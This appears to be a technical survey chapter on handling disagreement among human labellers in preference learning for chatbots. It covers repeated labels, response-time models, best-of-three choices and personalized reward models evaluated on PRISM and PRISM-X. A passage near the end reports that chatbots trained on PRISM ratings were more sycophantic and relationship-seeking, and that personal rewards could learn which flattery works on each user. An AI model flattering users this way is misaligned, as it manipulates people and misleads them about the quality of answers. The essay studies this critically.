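The fair coin is an optimistic assumption, because people with no preference may still lean towards one kind of answer. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and 75% of them pick the longer answer when forced to choose, while people with a preference are evenly divided. The longer answer then gets 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60% of the choices. If the analyst doesn't know how people choose when they have no preference, the labels no longer determine even μ.

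### Asking the same person twice

If the same people answer a question twice, the analyst can compare two rates: how often two different people disagree, and how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

Someone who chooses A with probability p gives different answers when asked twice with probability 2p(1 − p). Two people drawn at random disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the pooled rate of choosing A. The second probability exceeds the average of the first by twice the variance of p across people. With answers coded as ±1, τ is four times that variance.

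In the 60/40 population from the first section, two people disagree 48.7% of the time and one person changes their answer 18% of the time. The difference is 30.7 points, so τ is 0.614, four times the between-person variance of 0.1536. If everyone chose A with probability 0.58, both rates would be 48.7% and τ would be zero.

Asking a labeller to repeat a comparison cannot distinguish wavering from indifference, because someone who has no preference and picks at random is as inconsistent as someone who wavers. A "no preference" button separates these two cases, but it doesn't measure lasting disagreement between labellers.

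| Population that splits 50 to 50 | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Would press "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A single "no preference" button may not be enough, because people might press it when the answers are equally good or when each is better in a different way and they can't weigh one against the other. Separate buttons can distinguish these cases, like the "tie" and "can't tell" options that Christiano and colleagues offered their contractors. The theory also assumes that people press the button only when they have no preference, but some labellers will surely press it to avoid reading two long answers.

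Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data that met its assumptions. A program had to decide for each question whether to average out the noise, personalise the chatbot or ask for more detail. With anonymous forced choices, it did little better than chance. It could detect lasting disagreement from repeats and indifference from the button, but it needed both to get all three decisions right.

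Estimating τ separately for every question would take many more labels than the one per question in a typical dataset. For the populations in that test, the theoretical guarantee for a single question requires about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers to be 95% sure of the right decision. The simulations needed far fewer, at most 64 repeated pairs alongside 512 anonymous labels.

The average of τ over many questions is much easier to estimate. For each of 1,000 questions, a developer could have one person answer twice and another person answer once, then compare how often the first person's two answers differ with how often the two people disagree. If every question had the same split as the 60/40 population, the standard error of the difference between these rates would be about two percentage points. This would show how much of a dataset's disagreement is lasting, though not which questions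 it comes from.

The biggest practical problem is memory. The formula requires a person's two answers to be independent once we know that person's lasting preference. Suppose everyone chooses A with probability 0.58, but half recall their first answer and repeat it. The rate of changed answers falls from 48.7% to 24.4%, and the formula gives τ = 0.49 when the true value is zero. Developers can scatter the repeats, as Thurstone did, or wait a few weeks. If they wait too long, people may change their minds, and the formula counts that as noise. Without a wait, a bad mood can affect both answers and look like a lasting preference.

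Even an accurate τ doesn't show why labellers differ, because two who understand the instructions differently can disagree just as consistently as two with different values.

### How many repeats average utility needs

Two answers per person are enough to measure lasting disagreement, but not to identify the item with the higher average utility. In the 70/30 population from the previous section, model A wins 51.7% of the votes although model B's average utility is 0.5 higher. Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each person must repeat a comparison to make it possible to tell which item has the higher average utility.

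With β = 1, a person who chooses A with probability p has a utility gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). Writing q for 1 − p, this equals an endless sum:

gap = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

The chance that the person chooses A k times in a row is p^k, so d answers per person can only provide information about the first d terms. Aiyer and Shao's estimator gives each person a score based on W, the number of times they chose A:

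score = H(W) − H(d − W)

where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the nth harmonic number and H(0) = 0. Someone who chooses A four times out of five scores 2.08 − 1 = 1.08. Someone who chooses A every time scores 2.28, whereas the usual estimate of their gap, ln(5/0), would be infinite. The expected score is exactly the sum of the first d terms.

For the 70/30 population, this gives the following averages.

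| Answers per person | Expected average score (positive favours A) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.023 |
| 5 | −0.003 |
| 10 | −0.128 |
| 20 | −0.275 |
| Unlimited | −0.5 |

A second answer from each person never changes the ranking here. Because p + q = 1, the second term of the sum is always half the first, so the score has the same sign as the pooled vote. The sign becomes correct at five answers each, but the average is only −0.003, and it would take about a million people for that to be two standard errors below zero. With ten answers each, about 800 people would be enough.

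In general, the number of repeats must grow in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must reflect correctly. Aiyer and Shao prove that the harmonic estimator achieves this rate and that no method can improve on it. For any number of repeats d, they construct two populations that produce identical patterns of d answers but have opposite rankings by average utility.

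Logarithmic growth keeps the number of repeats low only when β is small. For utilities between 0 and 1, the bound on the estimator's remaining error contains the factor σ(β)^(d+1). Each extra answer reduces this factor by 27% at β = 1, but by less than 2% at β = 4, the value for the 70/30 population after its utilities are rescaled to that range. More consistent people therefore need more repeats, since someone who gives the same answer ten times in a row could have a large utility gap between the two options or a much larger one.

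The obvious alternative is to estimate each person's gap by maximum likelihood, limit it to the possible range, and average the results. The number of repeats this requires can grow in proportion to 1/ε². For people with extreme preferences, the limit cuts off overestimates but not underestimates, which creates a bias that adding more people doesn't remove. In one simulation with ε = 0.002, this method needed 24,576 answers per person, compared with 12 for the harmonic estimator.

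Aiyer and Shao also have a version that asks a random number of questions. Most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times, so the estimator gives later terms extra weight to make up for the people who stopped early. In their tests, this version needed at most 2.2 answers on average, but its estimates are noisier, so it needs more people. On one hard test, the harmonic estimator found the right ranking 60% of the time with 100,000 people or questions and 32 answers for each. The random version needed a million to reach 64%, but used about 2.3 million answers in total instead of 3.2 million.

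Single votes did better in their tests based on Arena data. They sorted real prompts into 30 groups, fitted scores for each group, and used the scores to construct utilities for five chatbots. With the actual mix of prompts, one simulated answer per comparison was enough to recover the ranking. Single answers failed only when the researchers shifted the mix at least 90% of the way towards one designed to be difficult, and the harmonic estimator then needed four answers per comparison.

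This is limited evidence that Arena's ranking is safe. The test used a β of 1 and utilities between 0 and 1, a range where the logistic curve is nearly straight and single votes rarely mislead. It varied the kind of question but included no differences between people who ask the same kind, and no one judged the same comparison twice.

Showing a visitor the same two answers twice would again let memory of the first choice influence the second. A leaderboard could instead show the visitor new answers from the same two models, but some of the variation in their choices would then come from differences between the answers.

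### Response times

People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, so a single timed choice contains some of the information that repeating the comparison would provide. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) estimate average utility from timed choices with the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s.

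In this model, a person compares two answers by accumulating evidence over time. The running total starts at zero and drifts at a rate v, the person's utility gap between the answers, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A if the total reaches a boundary b first, and B if it reaches −b first. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2b. A more cautious person has a higher boundary, and so takes longer and chooses more consistently.

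In the 70/30 population, b is 0.5. People in the majority have a gap of 1 and take 0.23 units of time to vote on average, while people in the minority have a gap of 4 and take 0.12. Votes for A therefore take about 40% longer than votes for B. If everyone had the same size of gap, votes for either model would take equally long on average, because in this model a person's choice and response time are independent. We can therefore tell from the difference in speed that B's supporters care more, even if each person votes only once and anonymously.

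The estimator counts a vote for A as positive and a vote for B as negative, weights each vote by its speed, and adds them up. With b = 0.5, a vote after 0.1 units of time has a weight of 3.0, one after 0.2 has a weight of 0.65, and one after 0.4 has a weight of 0.03. Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth weighting makes a person's expected weighted vote equal to their gap, whatever the gap is. The average over people then approaches the average gap as the number of people grows. The impossibility result of Shirali and colleagues doesn't apply here because it covers methods that use only choices. In the terms of the previous section, the distortion falls to 1.

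The analyst doesn't need to know b in advance and can estimate it from the shortest response times, because very fast answers become rare at a rate that depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. However, this makes the method depend on the answers that are most likely to be accidental clicks.

The proof also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. Suppose two people both have a gap of 1, but the first has a boundary of 0.5 and the second, who is more careful, has a boundary of 1. The first takes 0.23 units of time on average and the second takes 0.76. A weighting based on the lower boundary would almost ignore the second person's votes, although both care equally. Using response times therefore still requires the familiar assumption that β is the same for everyone.

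Reading time is another problem, because the basic model treats all the recorded time as time spent deciding. That is reasonable for a choice between two snacks, but when people compare two chatbot answers of 400 words each, they spend most of the time reading. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for reading time and for unequal boundaries.

On simulated choices, adding more people eventually stopped reducing the error of an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit but kept reducing the error of the response-time estimator. The test on real people used an existing experiment in which 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The researchers first estimated each participant's weights on money and delay from all of that person's choices and averaged them, then tried to recover the direction of this average from anonymous samples.

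With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target (an error of about 4 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry (about 6.5 degrees). The improvement is small, and the task had only two simple features and very little to read. Common preference datasets for chatbots don't include response times, so nobody can yet repeat the test on them.

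Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a much weaker assumption. They require only that, within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one labeller, a faster answer indicates a stronger preference. This allows for labellers who are slow at everything. The method sorts each labeller's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. For two comparisons, where s₁ is the predicted gap in favour of the chosen item in the faster one and s₂ the gap in the slower one, training maximises

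e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The first factor increases with the gap for the faster comparison. The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero, which pushes both gaps to be positive. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. On synthetic data with simulated response times, this method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as Bradley-Terry to perform as well.

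ResponseRank fits one utility function for everyone, so it improves the estimate of a shared reward without revealing who disagrees. If two camps give conflicting labels and both answer quickly, it treats both labels as strong preferences. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues inferred preference strength from agreement between labellers instead of response time. That works if people disagree because the answers are close in quality. But agreement is also low when a question divides people into two camps with strong preferences, and the method would then train the reward model to treat that question as unimportant.

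### Choosing the best of three

In the last design, each person picks the best of three answers, once and anonymously, without repeated labels or response times. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that these choices can identify the whole distribution of tastes in the population.

The model is mixed logit, the same one used in the household surveys. Suppose half the population puts weights w on an answer's features and the other half puts the opposite weights, −w. If the first half prefers one answer to another with probability σ(d), the second half prefers it with probability σ(−d). These probabilities sum to 1, so every comparison splits 50 to 50 across the population. Mild and extreme opposition therefore produce the same split, however many pairs people compare.

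Suppose people compare a short, a medium and a long answer, and half of them like length while half dislike it. Each step up in length adds w to the first group's utility and subtracts w from the second's.

| Size of w | Short against long | Choose medium from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | 2% |

When tastes are strong, the medium answer is nobody's favourite, so labellers choose it less often as the two camps move apart. A comparison between only two answers doesn't include a compromise that labellers could reject.

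The general result, a 2012 theorem from econometrics, requires utility to be a weighted sum of features the analyst already knows. The answers shown must vary enough in every feature, including small variations around zero, and must be chosen independently of the person's tastes. The distribution of tastes must not have extremely heavy tails. The noise must be Gumbel noise of a fixed size, so people who are merely more erratic again appear to have smaller weights.

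The researchers tested the idea with simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once from either two or three short phrases describing a person's habits. The researchers then used an algorithm to try to sort the users into types and train a language model for each type.

| Data | Accuracy, type 1 | Accuracy, type 2 (opposite of 1) | Accuracy, type 3 |
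|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding the third phrase improved results for the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but they remained far below the results with known types. Some of the gain may come from a choice among three options carrying more information than a choice between two. Identifiability assumes unlimited data, and the share choosing the middle option may be a weak signal when a reward model has thousands of features instead of one.

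Many developers may already have data of this kind. The InstructGPT rankings, for example, identify the best response in many sets of three, but Ouyang and colleagues used them only as pairwise comparisons to fit a single reward model.

### Costs and assumptions

The designs answer different questions, and the cheap ones generally need stronger assumptions.

| Addition | Extra cost | Main assumptions | What it reveals |
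|---|---|---|---|
| A second answer from the same person | One more answer per repeated question | People don't remember their first answer | How much disagreement lasts |
| "No preference" button | Almost none | People press it only when they have no preference | How many people are indifferent |
| Many answers from the same person | High | No memory; Bradley-Terry choices with the same known β | Average utility |
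| Response time | Almost none | Equal caution; the time reflects deciding and not reading | Average utility |
| Best of three | One more answer to read | Utility is a weighted sum of known features | The distribution of tastes |

Asking the same person the same question twice gives a developer the most direct evidence of whether conflicting labels are noise, because it requires no model of how utility turns into choices. Only some questions need to be repeated, and Saravanan and colleagues have in mind a small set of them alongside ordinary anonymous labels. The same set could test whether response times are worth using. If a quick answer indicates a strong preference, people who answered a question quickly the first time should be less likely to change their answer the second time.

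## Reward models fitted to each person

Repeating a question shows how much of the disagreement in a dataset is lasting. If the dataset also records who gave each answer, a developer can fit a reward model to each person. But most people supply only a handful of answers, and much of the evidence that these models work comes from simulated people.

### 1,500 people whose answers stay linked

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They matched a sample of 300 people in the UK and another of 300 in the US to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

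Participants first described themselves and how they thought an AI should behave. Most then held six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each later turn. This produced 68,371 rated answers.

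When a person rates two answers to the same message, the two ratings form one comparison, but a lead of one point then produces the same label as a lead of 80 points.

Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89. They disagreed about how important it was for a chatbot to share their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). People who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers. Model rankings also varied by region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, though part of this may be chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people were also noisy. The most popular model in the US sample would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time against three other models drawn at random.

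Participants wrote their own messages and did not repeat them, so these figures mix lasting tastes with differences between conversations and chance in each rating. A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much is chance. The participants were invited back two years later, and 530 took part. They talked to four models side by side, then rated and ranked the four conversations. The highest-rated conversation was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Excluding ties, the ratings and rankings put about 79% of pairs in the same order. Each person made both judgments about the same conversations in one sitting, so even a perfect model of that person would often be wrong.

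Larger datasets of this kind now exist. Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) has almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries.

### What one earlier answer is worth

In the 60/40 population from the first section, each camp chooses its preferred answer with probability 0.9. A reward model without information about who is answering should always predict A, and will be right 58% of the time. Suppose a second question divides the same two camps in the same way. A model given a person's first answer can predict the same side again and be right 82% of the time. If everyone instead chose A with probability 0.58 on each question, the first answer would not raise accuracy above 58%.

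Knowing who gave each answer therefore helps only if people differ in lasting ways and a person's answer to one question helps predict their answer to the next. Training a separate reward model for each person would require thousands of answers from everyone, so practical methods share nearly all of the model across people and fit only a small part to each person.

### A latent variable for each person

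Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each person by a short list of numbers, z. Nobody observes z, so a network called the encoder estimates it from a few of the person's comparisons. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, which leaves room for doubt when there are few answers. The reward model then takes both the answer and z as input:

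P(A over B) = σ(R(A, z) − R(B, z))

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

average log-probability of the labels − k × (distance of z's distribution from a standard bell curve)

The distance is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The penalty pulls z towards the average person unless the answers justify moving it, and k sets the penalty's strength. For a new person, the developer runs the encoder on that person's answers without retraining.

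As with Ana's utilities, comparisons do not determine the scale of each person's rewards, and in practice the scale varied widely with z. In one version, Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average chance that the person prefers that item to another. This personal Borda count puts everyone's rewards between 0 and 1.

In the language tests, each new person answered two to eight questions, or one to four in the pets test. All of the people were simulated.

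| Simulated people | Single reward model | With a latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Two pet lovers, only the pairs they disagree on | 63% | 100% |
| Two pet lovers, all pairs | 95% | 100% |
| Two types, one wanting helpfulness and one honesty | 50% | 75% |
| Four types | 53% | 61% |

The researchers removed the pairs on which the types agreed, which inflates the gain in the third row. If two equally common types always disagree, no single reward model can exceed 50% accuracy. The second row is a better guide to what happens when people agree about most things.

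Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got much weaker results with the method. On their versions of the last two datasets, with a newer language model, adding the latent variable raised accuracy from 62.3% to 62.4% with two types and left it at about 57% with four. A single reward model did better than chance with two types, so their data were probably less evenly divided. But with four types, they found that z carried no information about the person at any setting they tried. Because training penalizes the use of z, and a powerful reward model can predict many labels from the text alone, the model can learn to ignore z, which leaves an ordinary single reward model.

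Kim and Kim address this by creating an imaginary opposite for each person, swapping every chosen answer with the rejected one. If z has captured a person's preferences, the opposite's z should have the same numbers with the signs reversed, so they train the encoder to produce this pattern. Together with some changes to the network, this training raised accuracy to 63.3% with two types of simulated people and 61.6% with four.

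### Shared reward functions with personal weights

Another approach learns a few reward functions for everyone and gives each person their own weights on them:

R_person(A) = w₁ × B₁(A) + w₂ × B₂(A) + … + w_K × B_K(A)

This has the same form as the refrigerator customers' utilities, but the features are now functions B that the model has to learn from the comparisons, instead of price and running costs. Suppose B₁ turns out to measure accuracy and B₂ brevity, and answer A scores 0.5 higher than the other answer on B₁ and 1 higher on B₂. Ana's weights are 1 and 1, so her gap is 1.5 in favour of A and she chooses it 82% of the time. Ben's weights are 1 and −1, so his gap is −0.5 and he chooses A 38% of the time. For a new person, the developer keeps the functions fixed and estimates only K weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a reward model.

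*LoRe* (2025) applies this idea to real people. In one test on Reddit summaries, each new person supplied 50 comparisons. In PRISM, the researchers learned the shared functions from 643 people and estimated weights for 643 others, with fewer than four examples per person on average. They also found that Poddar's latent variable hardly changed when a new person supplied more examples.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a similar model but needs different people to judge the same prompts to identify where they disagree. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the researchers used a version of the dataset with judgments added by language models. Their other test used 84 simulated users with 100 preferences each.

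The clearest evidence from real people comes from *PRISM-X*, although it trains the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Kirk and colleagues used the participants' own ratings from 2023 to give each person a personally weighted mixture of shared components, as in the formula above. Here each component is a block of ten vectors that goes in front of the user's message as if it were ten extra words. The training loss measured both how well the chatbot fitted each person with their own mixture and how well it fitted everyone with one generic mixture, which new users would get.

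Participants compared this chatbot with three others without knowing which was which. One was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, one was the original Llama model with eight billion parameters, and one had a written description of the participant in its instructions.

| Chatbot | First answer chosen as best | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personal mixture | 31.8% | +5.8 |
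| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on PRISM, whether pooled or personal. In a head-to-head comparison of first answers, the personal chatbot would beat the pooled one about 53% of the time, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. After a full conversation, people did not rank either one first significantly more often. The ratings did favour the personal chatbot, by 1.5 points out of 100. Using the written description gave worse results than leaving it out, largely because it made the answers shorter.

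The experiment shows that personalized training on this amount of data helps very little, but it doesn't show that people hardly differ. Each participant had supplied only a few conversations, and the pooled chatbot could already adapt to people's tastes through their messages, because people with different tastes tend to ask for different things.

### Real people and their simulated twins

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the part of each participant, using that person's profile. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held the conversations itself. Guessing would give 25%, while the participants' own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time.

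The simulated judgments, averaged over everyone, gave the four chatbots nearly the right scores. But when GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it ranked the pooled chatbot above the personal one, so a developer who relied on it would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether personalisation helped. This is a good reason to discount the 25-point gains on simulated people, whose tastes also fall into a few distinct types.

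### Learning a new person from examples in the prompt

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from earlier comparisons included in its input. The method uses no separate encoder or weights fitted to each person. To adapt to someone new, the model needs examples of their comparisons but no retraining.

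In the simplified network they analyse, each earlier comparison casts a vote on the new one:

P(A over B) = σ(average of [label × similarity to the new comparison])

The label is +1 or −1, and training determines what counts as similar. If someone picked the shorter answer in four earlier pairs, all four votes favour the shorter answer in the new pair.

Averaging a person's votes understates strong preferences. Suppose each pair differs by one unit of length and a person puts weight w on length. Their average label is then 0.46 if w = 1 and 0.96 if w = 4, so a preference four times as strong only about doubles the average label. A network tuned to estimate w correctly for the first person would estimate w = 2.1 for the second, and would predict that they choose the longer answer 89% of the time instead of 98%. More examples do not help, because the error remains even when the average label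 is exact.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof is limited to a one-layer network that can only rescale the average label. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed β, unlimited varied comparisons from one person would determine that person's weights, and a more flexible network could in principle recover them.

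They solve this by adding response times, using the drift-diffusion model from the previous section. With boundaries at ½ and −½, the average label divided by the average response time equals twice the utility gap, so the estimate no longer compresses strong preferences. The averages have to come from several people with the same tastes, or from repeated answers.

Using response times raised the simplified network's accuracy from 78% to 89% on simulated people unlike those in training. The test on real people used data from an older experiment in which 42 participants made 60 to 200 choices each. Each option was a pair of foods, and the participant would get one of the two at random. The table gives the accuracy for participants left out of training.

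| Earlier choices in the prompt | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Sixteen choices with response times are clearly better than four without. But Sun and colleagues did not test a single reward model for all participants on these choices, so the gain from adapting to each person is unknown. It could be small, because the network received each participant's own ratings of the foods, and a shared rule such as "choose the pair you rated higher" might predict the choices well from those ratings.

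### Scoring labellers for reliability

All of these methods assume that people want different things. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume instead that one reward is right for everyone and that people differ in how reliably they recognise it:

P(A over B) = σ(s(traits) × (R(A) − R(B)))

Here s is a weighted sum of the labeller's traits, such as age, education, religion and experience with chatbots. This is the scale model that economists disputed in the household surveys, with traits in place of a random β. The loss has no simple minimum when the reward and s both vary, so the algorithm alternates between improving the reward with s fixed and improving s with the reward fixed. One trait's weight must be fixed, because otherwise doubling s and halving every reward would change nothing.

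Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM's opening turns. Estimated reliability was higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group (+0.28). It was also higher for people somewhat familiar with language models (+0.20) and people in the US (+0.16), and lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model (−0.08) and those in the "other" category for religion (−0.04). The researchers interpret these numbers as differences in rationality.

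That interpretation is hard to defend. In this model, a group is reliable if its answers fit the shared reward, which depends most on the groups that supply the most answers. The model therefore cannot distinguish a careful minority with different tastes from a careless one.

Suppose the shared reward puts A ahead of B by 2. A group with s = 1 chooses A 88% of the time. Another group splits evenly because half its members firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, so its fitted s is 0 and its labels have no effect on the reward model. A third group chooses A only 12% of the time, which gives s = −1, so each of its votes for B raises the reward for A. Liu and colleagues describe labellers with a negative s as non-expert or even adversarial.

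Each person has one s for all questions, so disagreement on one topic can also distort how the model treats their answers on another. If a group agrees with everyone else about recipes but holds the opposite view on religion, with equal numbers of questions on each topic and a gap of 2 for every question, the best-fitting s is 0. The model then discards the group's good answers about recipes as well.

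Some labellers click at random, but repeated questions or questions with known answers are a safer way to find them. Liu and colleagues show that allowing for uncertainty in the reward usually helps when a program picks the best of several answers, but their main experiments don't show that the reliability scores improve the reward itself.

### Objections to personal rewards

The most immediate problem is the shortage of answers from each person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) started with 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena and kept 131 after filtering for data suited to personalisation. It kept 723 of the 1,500 users in PRISM. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a Reddit dataset with about 3,750 comparisons per person, but only 40 people. Choosing questions well may make up for some of the shortage, since there is no point in asking a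 new user to compare two answers that everyone ranks the same way. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues chose the questions whose answers would reveal most about z and needed half as many.

When a person has given only a few answers, those answers may also be mistakes. In the 60/40 population, someone who chooses B once still has a 14% chance of belonging to the camp that prefers A. Accounting for this lowers the predicted probability that they choose B next time to 79%, from the 90% that would apply if they were certain to prefer B. The latent variable's penalty has a similar effect. When Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of each simulated person's answers at random, their method was still more accurate than a single reward model, and longer sets of answers helped. With half the answers flipped, the two were equally accurate.

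Real errors may be harder to deal with, since a person in a bad mood can give misleading answers for a whole session. *PRISM-X* is somewhat reassuring. Its personal chatbot learned from two-year-old ratings, so any advantage it had must have come from lasting tastes. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

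Fitting a reward model to each person requires personal data. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked the text for identifying details and banned users of the dataset from trying to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain when people discuss abortion or religion. Using a latent variable avoids asking for age or ethnicity, but the variable is still a profile that the person can't easily read or correct. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that used their explicit judgments or stated wishes at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that inferred preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits. Pairwise comparisons are explicit judgments, so by this measure they are among the more acceptable methods.

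*PRISM-X* used another language model to grade the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for several traits, including sycophancy and seeking a relationship with the user. The two chatbots trained on PRISM scored 0.50 higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking. People gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, and each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher. One of the two chatbots trained on PRISM was the pooled one, so this result is not evidence that personal rewards produce more sycophancy than shared ones. But a personal reward can learn which compliments work on each person, and a more accurate one would do this better. People also rewarded specific, concrete answers about twice as strongly as sycophancy, so a developer could penalise sycophancy and keep much of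 what users like, though this would mean deliberately overruling some of their stated preferences.

Finally, some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a chatbot will help a stranger make a weapon, even if its manners vary from user to user. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and that it is unavoidable when the system can't tell who is using it. Personal rewards can still inform such decisions, because a developer can average them in a way that anonymous votes do not allow. Even linking each label to one other label from the same person allows an approximate correction towards average utility.

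The average depends on how the rewards are scaled and whose are included. If everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1, as in Poddar's version, someone with a mild preference about formatting counts as much as someone who needs the Pell Grant information. When Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 100 white Americans choose a model for everybody, the US sample as a whole did slightly better on average than when representative groups chose, but its non-white members did worse.
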